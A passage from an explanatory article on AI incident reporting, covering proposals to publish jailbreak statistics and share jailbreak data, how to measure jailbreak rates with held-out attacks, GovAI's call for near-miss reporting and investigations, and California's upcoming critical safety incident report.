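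Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often jailbreaks occur in each model, how severe they are and how long the fixes take, and they want developers to share jailbreak data as carmakers share crash data. These figures would be useful, but attackers' skill and effort change from month to month, so a falling count could mean that a model had improved or that attackers had moved on to another one. Testers could distinguish these cases by rerunning a fixed set of held-out attacks on every version, as long as they also kept adding new attacks alongside it.

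GovAI would go further and require reports of near misses, independent investigation of serious incidents, and follow-up to ensure developers carry out their planned fixes. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The individual reports behind it are exempt from the state's public records law, and they probably won't include one on the Hugging Face breach.
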